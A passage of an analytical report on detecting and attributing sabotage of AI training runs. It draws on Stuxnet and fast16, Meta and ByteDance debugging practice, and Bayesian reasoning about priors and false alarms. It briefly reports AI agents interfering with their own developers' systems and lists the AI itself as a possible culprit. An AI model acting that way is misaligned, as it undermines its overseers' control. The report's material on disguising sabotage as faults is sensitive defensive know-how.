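The Obama administration internally estimated the delay at eighteen months to two years. Some experts inside and outside the government told Sanger they doubted this because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. Langner also estimated two years, although in *Stuxnet's Secret Twin* (2013) he calls the actual effect unclear because no one knows how many controllers the worm infected.

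Production figures give the sceptics some support. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while many of its centrifuges were failing. Iran also had plenty of replacements; Langner counts about 4,000 centrifuges in operation in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in stock. But the rise in output does not show that the attack was harmless, because, as Albright and colleagues note, production stayed far below what the machines were designed for, and Iran later had to feed in more gas to get the same amount of product.

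Accounts differ on when the largest loss happened. Officials cited by Sanger said that an attack a few weeks after the worm's discovery in 2010 temporarily knocked out nearly 1,000 centrifuges. The IAEA's figures show a loss of that size the winter before, but the number of cascades enriching uranium fell only from 24 in late May 2010 to 23 in late August. The officials may have confused the dates, or the plant may have recovered between inspections.

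It is hard to measure how much Stuxnet delayed Iran, because the centrifuges at Natanz were too unreliable for anyone to be sure how well the plant would have run without it. Disguising the sabotage as ordinary failure confused the Iranians, but it also made it hard for the attackers to tell how much they had achieved. A state that secretly sabotaged a rival's AI project would have the same difficulty.

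### Fast16 and the falsified simulations

A second case became public in April 2026, when the American security company SentinelOne described fast16, malware from about 2005. According to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*, the malware's name appears in leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and SentinelOne found signs that the United States may have developed it. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* explained that the malware falsified computer simulations of nuclear detonations.

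In an implosion bomb, high explosives squeeze a uranium core until it is dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. Engineers can test a design with LS-DYNA or AUTODYN, commercial programs that also simulate car crashes and other impacts. Fast16 altered these programs as the computer loaded them. It interfered only when a simulation involved high explosives and the core's density had passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only under the shock of such an implosion. From then on, the pressures the program calculated were too low.

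In one variant, the reported pressure would have fallen gradually to 1% of its true value as the density rose to 60. If the decline was linear, the reported pressure was about 3% too low at a density of 31 and 10% at 33. David Albright, the physicist who co-wrote the Natanz report, thinks errors of 1 to 5% would not have looked unusual. Symantec is less sure the deception worked, because an expert might have noticed that the altered figures no longer matched other figures that depended on them.

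Zetter explains in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that the engineers would have seen a design that did not compress the uranium enough, and might have revised their calculations or added explosive to correct a fault that did not exist. Iran's weapons programme had struggled with design problems and a lack of scientific knowledge before it halted in 2003, so another disappointing result would not have seemed strange. If the engineers had tried a different computer, they would probably have got the same answer, because fast16 copied itself to other machines on the network. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zetter that people in 2005 still mostly trusted their computers.

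The malware has separate instructions for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the instructions for one older version seem to have been added after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users noticed something odd, blamed the newer version and went back to the older one, which the attackers then targeted as well. If so, the users mistook sabotage for a software bug and responded much as an AI training team does when it returns to an earlier version of its code.

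This inference assumes that the attackers wrote the instructions in the order in which they appear. The attackers might also have learned late that some of their targets had used the old version all along. Symantec calls its evidence anecdotal and says that the users' reaction is unclear. Nobody knows whether the users ever found the malware.

Albright considers Iran the most likely target of fast16, given the date and the focus on uranium, but cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. The sabotage stayed hidden from the public for about two decades. A researcher at SentinelOne found a copy of fast16 in 2019 but could not work out its purpose until he and a colleague used AI to analyse it years later.

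### What carries over to AI training

Fast16 resembles an attack on AI training more closely than Stuxnet does, because it damaged a computation, while Stuxnet damaged centrifuges. A sabotaged centrifuge leaves wreckage, and American officials once spread the remains of one across a table in the White House Situation Room to show that Stuxnet worked. A falsified simulation leaves only a disappointing result, and a sabotaged training run might leave only a disappointing model. OffSeq's *fast16*, a summary of SentinelOne's research, calls the malware the first documented case of strategic sabotage aimed at extremely expensive computing work.

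Engineers and AI teams do not know beforehand exactly what result a computation should give. When the result falls short, they may wrongly blame the design, which can do more harm than the spoiled run. Engineers who believed the false pressures would have given up a design that worked. An AI team whose run had been corrupted might likewise decide that a good training method was useless and avoid it in later models. Silent data corruption from a defective chip can also mislead a team without any attacker, but it affects the work done on that chip, whereas fast16 produced the same error across the network.

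Fast16 depended on exact sequences of instructions in particular versions of commercial programs that changed only occasionally. AI developers change their training code constantly, so this kind of tampering would soon stop working unless the attacker targeted something more stable, such as a driver or chip firmware. Rehearsing the attack might be cheaper, though, because the attacker would need no uranium gas, only chips of the same type and a good knowledge of the rival's software.

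AI developers can also investigate failures more easily than Iran could. They can ask their suppliers for help, whereas Iran had smuggled in some of its equipment, and Siemens had stopped selling it controllers. They can load an old checkpoint and repeat part of a run, but a shattered rotor can't be reassembled and spun again. Outsiders, however, would know much less than they did about Natanz, where international inspectors had cameras and counted the cascades every few months. No such body monitors training clusters, so a foreign government accused of sabotage would have no neutral record to cite.

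Iran also had more time. Langner thinks it was in no great hurry to build up its uranium stockpile, and it could replace broken centrifuges with spares. An AI developer racing a rival would feel pressure to restart training before anyone understood the failure.

### Suspicion after the attack

Zetter writes that Stuxnet went on harming Iran's programme after its discovery, because engineers no longer trusted their computers and equipment and suspected sabotage whenever something went wrong. She expects the news about fast16 to have a similar effect. She does not quote any Iranian engineer on this loss of trust, but it fits the earlier reports of searched cascades and observers with radios. Stuxnet's discovery would have shown that those precautions were justified but had failed.

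This distrust can last without further attacks. Stuxnet's attackers already gained if the Iranians blamed themselves for the damage it did, and after its discovery they also gained if the Iranians spent weeks looking for an intruder when a bearing had worn out. Since SentinelOne's disclosure, anyone who ran LS-DYNA for a weapons programme in 2005 has reason to wonder which of the old results were real. The disclosure itself has also aroused suspicion. The title of the Chinese security company Antiy's response, *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, presents the disclosure as a display of American power.

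An AI developer that looked for saboteurs as Iran did would lose much of its training time. Meta's training job stops every 2.6 hours on average. If engineers paused it for three hours after each interruption to search for a saboteur, they would spend more time searching than training.

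## How engineers can tell sabotage from a fault

Engineers investigating a training failure usually find the machine where the trouble began, then try to reproduce the error, and then look for its cause. Meta and ByteDance have published detailed accounts of this work, which is meant to get the run going again rather than to establish blame. A team that suspected sabotage would also search for signs of an intruder.

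### Finding the machine

When a job hangs, every GPU is waiting, directly or through a chain of others, for one that has stopped. Salpekar and colleagues describe a diagnostic tool at Meta that reconstructs this chain. Every 5 to 20 seconds, it collects data from each GPU on its exchanges with the others. If the job hangs, the tool identifies the exchange that is holding up the rest, then the GPU that failed to join it or got stuck in it. If the job is only slow, the tool adds up the time each GPU spends in exchanges. The GPU causing the delay has the lowest total, because it always arrives last and never has to wait.

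To test the tool, Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs. It identified the right server in 97.8% of them, and in the other 33 or so it produced a short list that included the right one. That is very useful for repairs, but nothing in the tool's output distinguished these deliberate hangs from accidents. The tool also depends on data from the servers. An intruder who controlled a server might be able to falsify its data, as the first version of Stuxnet did with the sensor readings at Natanz.

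The location of a fault still provides some evidence. If one server logs a hardware error and the error stops when engineers replace the part, the cause was probably an accident. If the faults follow one project from machine to machine, the project's code may have a bug or somebody may be targeting it. Sabotage becomes more likely if the only thing the faulty servers have in common is that the same person logged in to all of them shortly before the faults. If a single server gives wrong results without an error message, the cause could be either a defective chip or an altered program.

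Meta's 37 numerical interruptions came from only seven servers, which suggests defective hardware, though a careful saboteur could imitate the pattern. To find the server that corrupted the 32 weights, the engineers looked up which one held that part of the model.

### Reproducing the error

Repeating an ordinary training run does not give exactly the same result. GPUs often add long lists of numbers in a varying order, and because they round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different total. Meta's engineers therefore set up deterministic training, which uses the same data at each step and turns off the optimisations that cause this variation. Healthy servers that start from the same state should then produce identical checkpoints. If one server's checkpoint differs from the others, that server has made an error.

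ByteDance has a test for errors that appear only when machines work together. In an example from Wan and colleagues, engineers divide 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, into six groups of four neighbours and run a reduced version of the job on each group. Suppose the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. The engineers then regroup the machines so that each group takes every sixth one, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 was in both failing groups. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is typical of silent data corruption. Every group could fail if a saboteur had altered the software on all 24 machines or if the code had a bug.

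Meta's comparison has a similar weakness, because servers that all run the same altered program will produce matching results. The engineers in the imaginary training run also learned little from returning to an earlier checkpoint. They used the same machines and software again, so they could not tell bad chips from a bug or an intruder.

A better test would be to repeat part of the run on different machines, with all the software freshly installed from trusted copies. If the result matches the original exactly, the cause probably lies in something both runs shared, such as the data or the design of the model. If it differs, something about the original machines or their software affected the result. This works well only if both runs are deterministic, since small differences are normal otherwise. ByteDance sometimes runs a similar test after changing its code, going back several steps and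 checking that the loss repeats exactly.

An error that persists on one server after engineers wipe and reinstall its software suggests a hardware fault, and so probably an accident. If the error disappears, the old software may have contained a bug, a damaged file or a malicious change. Many errors never recur, which could mean either an accident or an attack. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines behind a case of silent data corruption, and in its clusters Nvidia's diagnostic program catches only 70% of such faults. So a server that passes every test may still have a defective chip, or it may contain malicious code that runs only occasionally.

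### Explaining the error

A confirmed physical defect is good evidence of an accident, especially if the manufacturer finds the same flaw in other chips from the batch. But an attack may have caused the defect, as when Stuxnet broke centrifuge rotors. Someone could tamper with a training cluster's chip before delivery or alter its firmware so that it failed early, and engineers would then correctly report a broken chip but miss the attack.

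If the hardware passes its tests and a restart does not help, ByteDance's system reverts to an earlier version of the training code. If training then works, the system treats the recent changes as the cause, and the engineers who wrote those changes review them. Reverting removes malicious changes as well as mistakes, so its success does not show which of the two caused the failure.

Telling sabotage from a fault requires reading the code. A mistake usually occurs in code that has a legitimate purpose, which its author can explain. It is much harder to find an innocent reason for code that does damage only on certain machines while reporting normal values to the people monitoring the run. A skilled saboteur could avoid these signs by writing something that looked like an ordinary mistake, and even an expert reviewer might then be unable to judge the author's intent.

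### Looking for an intruder

Engineers can compare the software on the suspect machine with the publisher's original by using a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if even one character does. If the hashes differ, they can check who had access to the file and whether it changed before the first error. An unauthorised login, followed by an unexplained change and then by errors that the change would cause, is strong evidence of an attack. If the change went through the team's normal review and its author remembers making it, a mistake is more likely.

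If the engineers find nothing, the cause could still be either sabotage or a fault. An intruder may have deleted the login records or tampered with something the engineers did not check, such as the firmware or the training data. A matching hash does not rule out sabotage either, because an attacker may have altered the software before the publisher released it.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training, as reported in TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). The company later said the intern, Tian Keyu, had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how his team shared its computing resources.

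Others give different dates. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) describes a statement in which five people, writing under their own names, say the sabotage began in March. In a podcast released the same day, Tian said he had stopped or frozen another intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days because that intern had been stopping other people's jobs. He denied "poisoning" any models.

Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) retells the accusers' claim that the team mistook sabotage for technical trouble for more than four months. In their version, the first project affected was an image generator that used fewer than 100 GPUs. Its lead researcher spent weeks adjusting settings and checking files, and suspected that the shared storage was losing data. Training recovered after he bypassed the storage, downloaded a fresh copy of a model and locked it against changes. The recovery seemed to fit his theory,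 but the same steps would also have stopped someone from tampering with the files.

From May to July, a larger video project kept failing. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked on it in shifts around the clock. One machine out of about a hundred would produce wildly wrong numbers, then work normally when they tested it alone. They suspected the network, or a rounding problem in PyTorch, the software library they used for training. The accusers say Tian attended the debugging meetings, where he could hear what his colleagues planned to test next.

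The team discovered the tampering by chance. According to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), on 30 July a team member investigating another failure noticed that someone had changed PyTorch's data-loading code on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's regular users had logged in. The next day, the team found files in his personal directory that it linked to the earlier faults. An unsigned report, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, adds that the altered code was inside containers, the packaged software environments in which the jobs ran. The team's version-control system, which records changes to code, did not cover these containers.

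Most of these details come from people who accuse Tian, and he had not publicly answered their new allegations by mid-October 2026. iFeng checked the backgrounds of three witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on the video project's paper, which supports their claim that they were there. The login records show who had access to the machine but don't show who changed the code. Tian now admits to some interference, though, so the dispute is mainly about its methods and extent. In 2024 he had denied the accusation entirely, blamed another intern and complained to the police of defamation, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024).

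People online claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost over $10 million. ByteDance called these claims greatly exaggerated and said that the sabotage had not affected any of its commercial projects or online services.

ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. The first court rejected both demands but ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that he also had to forfeit his wages. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026. The award does not settle how long the interference lasted, since either ten days or five months of it could breach a contract.

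### The possible culprits

Even clear evidence of tampering does not show that a foreign government was responsible. At ByteDance, the suspect was a member of the team. Investigators would have to consider at least seven explanations for a failed run.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Why that evidence may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A defect that engineers can confirm and repeat | Someone may have caused the defect |
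| Careless insider | A faulty change with a legitimate purpose | A saboteur can disguise a change as a mistake |
| Malicious insider | A hidden change made from an employee's account | An outsider may have stolen the account |
| Criminal | A ransom demand or the theft of passwords | A state can imitate or hire criminals |
| Foreign state | Costly, patient work with no sign of a profit motive | A state can work through an insider or a supplier |
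| Supplier | The same fault at several customers | The supplier may have made a mistake or be a victim itself |
| The AI system | Harmful commands from an AI agent's account | Someone may have given the agent those instructions |

Some of these explanations can be true at once. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty* announced that an insider had been convicted of economic espionage that benefited China. He stole technology and did not sabotage anything, but an employee with similar access could do both.

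A supplier can also let an attacker in without knowing it. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) describes how a contributor to XZ Utils, a widely used free software package, spent two years earning its maintainers' trust and then added a backdoor in February 2024. In March 2026, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a popular software library for AI, according to Tencent's *The LiteLLM poisoning incident with 480 million downloads* (2026). A developer that installed either one would have received the malicious code from a source it trusted.

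Investigators must also consider the AI itself, since in 2026 AI agents interfered with their own developers' systems.

### How evidence gets lost

Wan and colleagues say that ByteDance's system prioritizes "rapid isolation, not precise localization". When a job on 9,600 GPUs hangs, the system may remove eight machines even though only one or two are faulty, because a longer search would leave thousands of GPUs idle. Across 19 large jobs, ByteDance resolved 33% of failures by removing machines straight away, 23% by retrying and 9% by returning to earlier code. Only 1% required the test that regroups the machines. If a retry works, the system assumes the fault was temporary. That is sensible when almost all failures are accidents, but a brief act of sabotage would also look like a temporary fault.

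Restarting can also destroy evidence. When ByteDance restarts a job from scratch, it rebuilds the software environment on each machine. If someone had altered a file in that environment, as the accusers say happened in the intern case, rebuilding it from a clean copy would stop the sabotage but also erase the proof. ByteDance's faster method keeps the environment in place, which preserves the altered file but lets it keep doing damage. To save time, the company also often holds back minor code updates until the next failure and installs them during the restart. If the fault then disappears, the reason may be the new code, the replacement machines, or chance. ByteDance records these updates, so investigators can at least find out what changed.

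Other records may never have been made, or may not last. Meta's tool for diagnosing hangs keeps its data temporarily in the server's main memory, which a reboot would erase, and Meta usually clears operating-system faults by rebooting. A team that did not record hashes of its installed files in the first week may be unable to show in the seventh that one of them has changed. Login records and early checkpoints may also be gone if nobody decided to keep them.

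Stopping a whole cluster to preserve evidence is expensive. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, stopping 100,000 of them for a day to copy the machines' disks costs $4.8 million. When engineers suspect only a few machines, they can set those aside and continue on spares. ByteDance keeps about four spare machines ready for a job that uses 1,024. But spares will not help if engineers suspect a program that runs on every machine. The developer must then either leave the cluster idle while engineers examine it, or resume training on machines that an intruder may still control.

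## How prior suspicion decides what an unexplained failure means

Investigators may find neither a broken part nor an intruder. Officials must then combine what little the engineers saw with their prior, the probability they gave to sabotage before the run failed. If the evidence is weak, their conclusion depends mostly on the prior, so two governments with different priors can draw opposite conclusions from the same failure without either making a logical error.

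### The same anomaly under two priors

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a prior with new evidence. The probabilities and costs in the examples below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often sabotaged training runs go visibly wrong. Suppose engineers see an unexplained anomaly in 60% of unsabotaged runs and 90% of sabotaged ones.

A government with a prior of 1% expects 10 sabotaged runs in every 1,000. Anomalies will appear in 9 of those and in 594 of the other 990, so the probability that an anomaly is due to sabotage is 9 in 603, or 1.5%. A government with a prior of 30% expects 300 sabotaged runs, with anomalies in 270 of them and in 420 of the other 700. For this government, the probability of sabotage given the same anomaly is 270 in 690, or 39%.

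In symbols, with S for sabotage, N for no sabotage and E for the evidence, the rule is:

P(S | E) = P(S) × P(E | S) / [P(S) × P(E | S) + P(N) × P(E | N)]

P(S) is the prior, and P(E | S) is the probability of seeing the evidence if sabotage took place. The rule is shorter when written in odds. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes how the CIA tested it in the form R = PL while he was an analyst there. P is the odds before the evidence, and R is the odds after it. L, the likelihood ratio, is how many times as probable the evidence is under one explanation as under the other. For the anomaly, L is 90% divided by 60%, or 1.5, which is weak evidence whatever the prior. If investigators found an altered file and an unauthorised login, L might be 500. That would raise the first government's probability of sabotage from 1% to 83% and the second's from 30% to more than 99%,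 so they would largely agree that sabotage had taken place.

The prior is the first part of the rule that officials have to supply, and the hardest to justify, because there is no record of past attacks on training runs to calculate it from. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider sabotage of AI models unlikely at current levels of capability, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build AGI and AI is not yet essential to developing weapons. They think this could change soon, and find it "quite plausible" that an attacker would put bugs into training infrastructure to slow a project down, especially during an intense arms race. By their reasoning, the prior would rise with political tension even if clusters kept failing exactly as before.

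A declared policy of sabotage also raises the prior before anything has failed. If a rival's announcement in January raises officials' prior probability of sabotage from 1% to 30%, they will judge an unexplained anomaly in March 39% likely to be sabotage instead of 1.5%, even though the announcement contained no information about the machines.

### Why a clean search reassures so little

Suppose the more suspicious government searches for signs of tampering and finds none. If its investigators would detect sabotage half the time, they will miss it in 135 of the 270 sabotaged runs with an anomaly. They will also find nothing in the 420 runs without sabotage, assuming they never mistake an innocent trace for tampering. The probability of sabotage therefore falls from 39% to 135 in 555, or about 24%. If they would detect sabotage only one time in five, the probability falls from 39% to about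 34%. To lower it to 1%, they would need to detect more than 98% of sabotage.

No one knows how often investigators would detect sabotage by a capable state. ByteDance's diagnostic program catches 70% of silent data corruption, but that rate is a poor guide because no one is trying to hide a chip defect. Iran's contractor ran a virus scan that found nothing while Stuxnet was on its computers.

Engineers can reassure officials more by finding an ordinary cause. Suppose they can confirm a physical defect behind 70% of innocent anomalies, but a saboteur can plant a convincing defect in only 5% of cases. Finding a defect would then cut the probability of sabotage from 39% to about 4%. A government that wants to rule out an attack may therefore learn more by spending longer looking for a fault than for an intruder.

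### Many failures, many false alarms

A large training run has hundreds of interruptions, and a team that checks each one for sabotage has hundreds of chances to be wrong. Computer security has long had this problem. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats an example from the researcher Stefan Axelsson, in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. If 10,000 people take the test, about 100 healthy people test positive alongside the one who is ill, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. People tend to overlook how rare the disease is and consider only the test's low error rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The paper's own detector of malicious computer commands produced far more false positives than its developers had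 expected, for the same reason. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that, two decades after Axelsson's warning, researchers still lacked a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

Meta's recurring job had 678 interruptions. If a test for sabotage wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, it would raise about three false alarms, and the chance of at least one would be 97%. If a saboteur had in fact caused one interruption and the test caught it, that case would be one of about four on the investigators' list. At the same rate, the imaginary seven-week run on 100,000 GPUs, which had 1,400 to 3,900 interruptions, would produce between 7 and 20 false alarms. That many would be tolerable for a security team, but not for a government that accused a rival each time.

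A government that sees a 30% chance that a training run was sabotaged should not assume a 30% chance that sabotage caused each interruption. A saboteur might cause three of 678 crashes, with ordinary faults causing the rest.

Officials can also go wrong by counting related failures as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the government with the 1% prior sees ten anomalies, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If they are independent, it should multiply its odds by 1.5 ten times, which raises the probability of sabotage to 37%. But if one faulty disk model caused all ten, they count as a single anomaly, and the probability is only about 1.5%. CIA analysts met a similar difficulty, which Zlotnick illustrates with a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. An analyst who already expects extreme pressure short of war would find the troop movements almost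 as likely without an invasion, so their likelihood ratio would be close to 1, even though they look like a clear sign of invasion in hindsight. Similarly, once engineers suspect a bad batch of GPUs, another week of broken GPUs hardly helps them choose between the bad batch and sabotage.

### How long a rise in failures takes to notice

A team could check whether the cluster is failing more often than it used to, instead of examining each interruption. But counts vary by chance. If failures are independent, the standard deviation of a count, a measure of its usual variation, is roughly the square root of the expected number. If engineers expect 400 interruptions, the standard deviation is about 20, so a count of 440, a 10% rise, is about two standard deviations above the expected number.

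Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had 9.2 interruptions a day. At that rate, engineers would expect 400 interruptions in about 43 days, enough for a 10% rise to stand out. A 5% rise stands out as clearly only when they expect 1,600, which takes about 174 days. Larger clusters reach these counts sooner. One with 100,000 GPUs and 29 interruptions a day would need two weeks for the 10% rise and eight weeks for the 5% rise.

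Even then, the result is far from certain. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, the count would still be that high by chance about one time in 44, and a real 10% rise in the rate would produce such a count only about half the time.

These calculations assume that failures are independent and that the normal rate is constant and known to engineers. Real clusters break all of these assumptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 numerical interruptions to seven servers, about five per server. If every fault caused five interruptions instead of one, engineers would need five times as long to notice a 10% rise, or about 217 days.

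The normal failure rate also varies. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, followed two Meta clusters for eleven months. In the larger one, with 16,000 GPUs, the monthly average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, and a few machines with bad network links pushed the rate up in the summer of 2024. If a saboteur raised the failure rate by 10%, engineers would not notice the increase in a rate that already varies sevenfold. They could not have used the second cluster as a baseline either. Meta built both to the same design, but the larger one averaged 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day and the smaller one 2.3, possibly because they ran different kinds of work.

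Kokolis and colleagues also found that the recorded failure rate tended to rise whenever Meta added a new health check, because the check revealed failures that had probably been happening already. A government that has just become worried about sabotage could order closer monitoring, find more failures as a result, and mistake the increase for evidence of sabotage.

Counting failures separately by cause makes sabotage easier to detect. Meta's job had about one network switch or cable failure every two days. If a saboteur increased total failures by 10%, all of them of this type, such failures would almost triple, and engineers would probably notice within a week or two. But counting this way also produces more false alarms. Meta's list has sixteen causes, and if each has a one-in-44 chance of looking too high in a given period, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will.

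### How much suspicion justifies action

Whether a government should accuse its rival when the probability of an attack is 39% depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *M* the harm from ignoring a real attack, and *F* the harm from a wrong accusation. Doing nothing has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and accusing the rival has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*. The government should accuse the rival when the first is larger, which happens when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

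If the two mistakes are equally harmful, this threshold is 50%, and a government that puts the probability of sabotage at 39% should not accuse its rival. If ignoring an attack would be four times as harmful, the threshold drops to 20%. The same government should then accuse its rival, even after a search that finds no evidence of sabotage lowers its estimate to 24%. The government that started from 1% would need to think ignoring an attack was 66 times as harmful as a wrong accusation before it acted on the anomaly.

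How much evidence is needed to justify acting depends on how the harm of ignoring an attack compares with the harm of a wrong accusation. Officials who believe that the loser of an AI race will be at the winner's mercy will see ignoring an attack as very harmful, so they will act on little evidence. But the same race can also make a wrong accusation more harmful, if the accused state might respond by attacking datacentres. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* describes how retaliation against an innocent party can start a chain of aggression between two states that had been at peace. If both harms double, the evidence needed stays the same. The evidence needed also depends on the action. Changing every password in the company does little harm if nobody attacked, so a small suspicion justifies it, while a military strike requires something close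 to proof.

How a government should balance false alarms against missed attacks also depends on these costs. The table compares three rules on the same 1,000 runs, 300 of them sabotaged. It assumes that investigators discover half of the sabotage in runs that show an anomaly. The last three columns give the total cost, counting each wrong accusation as 1.

| The government accuses its rival | False alarms | Missed attacks | Cost if a missed attack costs 1 | If it costs 4 | If it costs 10 |
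|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every run | 700 | 0 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| After every unexplained anomaly | 420 | 30 | 450 | 540 | 720 |
| Only if investigators find tampering | 0 | 165 | 165 | 660 | 1,650 |

When missing sabotage is as harmful as making a false accusation, the government does best to wait for proof of tampering. When missing sabotage is four times as harmful, it does better to accuse after every anomaly, though 420 of its 690 accusations will be wrong. At ten times, the rule with the least expected harm is to accuse the rival after every run, even when nothing unusual happened. This would be an absurd policy, but it shows that a high prior and high stakes can lead a government to accuse a rival without any evidence.

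*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) builds a similar threshold into a formal model of cyberattacks. If the loss from retaliating against an innocent state is set at 1, a government in the model should retaliate when the benefit is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent. With a benefit of 0.7, it should retaliate once the probability of guilt passes 30%. That probability depends on the technical evidence and on how aggressive the government expects the suspect to be, so a state with a worse reputation faces more retaliation for the same signal. The model assumes that retaliation is never worthwhile for a government that sees nothing unusual.

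In their model, false alarms also weaken deterrence, an effect the table leaves out. A rival is deterred by the extra risk of punishment that an attack brings. If the government makes an accusation after every anomaly, a rival that attacks is accused 90% of the time, but one that does nothing is still accused 60% of the time, so attacking adds 30 percentage points to its risk. If the government waits for evidence of tampering, an attacker is accused 45% of the time and an innocent state never is, so attacking adds 45 points. With these numbers, waiting for evidence deters attacks better, even though the government accuses fewer attackers.

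### Whether governments reason this way

An obvious objection is that no cabinet works out likelihood ratios after a failed training run. In *War and Chance* (2019), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman documents that officials often avoid probabilities altogether. The CIA's experiments with Bayes' rule had mixed results. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account of three such studies by the analysts who carried them out, calls the one on the Middle East the most complex and the least satisfying. Zlotnick cites critics who complained that analysts would never agree on exact figures, and replies that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, but the disagreement is harder to see.

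However, the argument about priors holds even if nobody calculates anything, as long as officials find the same event more suspicious when they already expect an attack. There is good evidence that they do, and the clearest comes from NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. The supplement to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) draws on the work of Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command. According to Blair, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence about the likelihood of war, and any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, strategic intelligence would already point to an attack, so one false reading from satellites or radar could be enough to produce that warning.

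NORAD worried that an inexplicable sensor outage might be the work of saboteurs, and in a nuclear crisis it would have counted such an outage as a positive sign of attack. A failed AI training run is a very similar case, because officials who don't know why a machine stopped working decide what the failure means from the state of relations with the rival. In calmer times the United States handled ambiguous warnings routinely. Between 1977 and 1983 it held 43 to 255 low-level conferences a year about possible missile launches, and never raised more than two a year to the next level. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used NORAD's false-alarm data to estimate the danger if both superpowers were ready to launch on warning. It estimated about a 50% chance of a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis.

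NORAD's formula gave the prior more weight than Bayes' rule would. If sensors often fail for no clear reason, an outage has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should leave a prior of 30% at about 30%. NORAD would have treated the same outage as grounds for high confidence, because it counted to two. These procedures were meant for a crisis, and Barrett and colleagues do not report that NORAD ever applied them to a real outage during one. They are therefore evidence only of how officers planned to reason.

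Officials can also count their prior suspicion twice. Zlotnick points out that an analyst's opinion of a report's accuracy depends on what the analyst already believes. Analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never send missiles to Cuba tended to disbelieve refugees who said they had seen them. An investigator who already suspects sabotage might decide that an ambiguous login belonged to an intruder, then treat it as new evidence of sabotage. If the login is equally likely with or without sabotage, the probability of sabotage should stay at 39%. Treating the login as three times as likely under sabotage raises that probability to 66%.

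The Democratic National Committee made a similar error in 2018, two years after Russian agencies had hacked it. It told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. Baliga and colleagues count this as a false alarm, because the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the intruders to simulate a Russian attack. Prior suspicion was therefore only part of the reason for the error.

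Putting numbers on suspicion has had mixed effects in experiments. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that national security professionals who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information. But those who had to estimate the numbers themselves became more overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a later survey of 1,894 officials, in which statements they considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. If officials were as overconfident about a failed training run, a reported 90% chance of sabotage would be only slightly above the true 50% chance needed to treat the failure as sabotage, for a government that considers missing real sabotage and wrongly suspecting it equally bad.

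## Why naming the attacker is a separate problem

Suppose the engineers in the imaginary case find an altered driver, show that it corrupted the training run, and rule out an honest mistake. The government now knows that somebody sabotaged the run, but not who. *Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014) separates judging the act from judging the actor, using the attacks that disrupted several large American banks in 2012 as an example. A group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed responsibility. Researchers disagreed about whether to believe the claim, and Senator Joe Lieberman said Iran had carried out the attacks in response to American sanctions.

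### From the altered file to the government behind it

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into three levels, each with its own questions and its own kind of evidence.

| Level | What investigators ask | What they might find after a sabotaged training run |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | How did the attack work? | An engineer's stolen password and an altered driver |
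| Operational | What kind of operation was it, and what did it require? | Months of preparation and a close knowledge of the developer's software |
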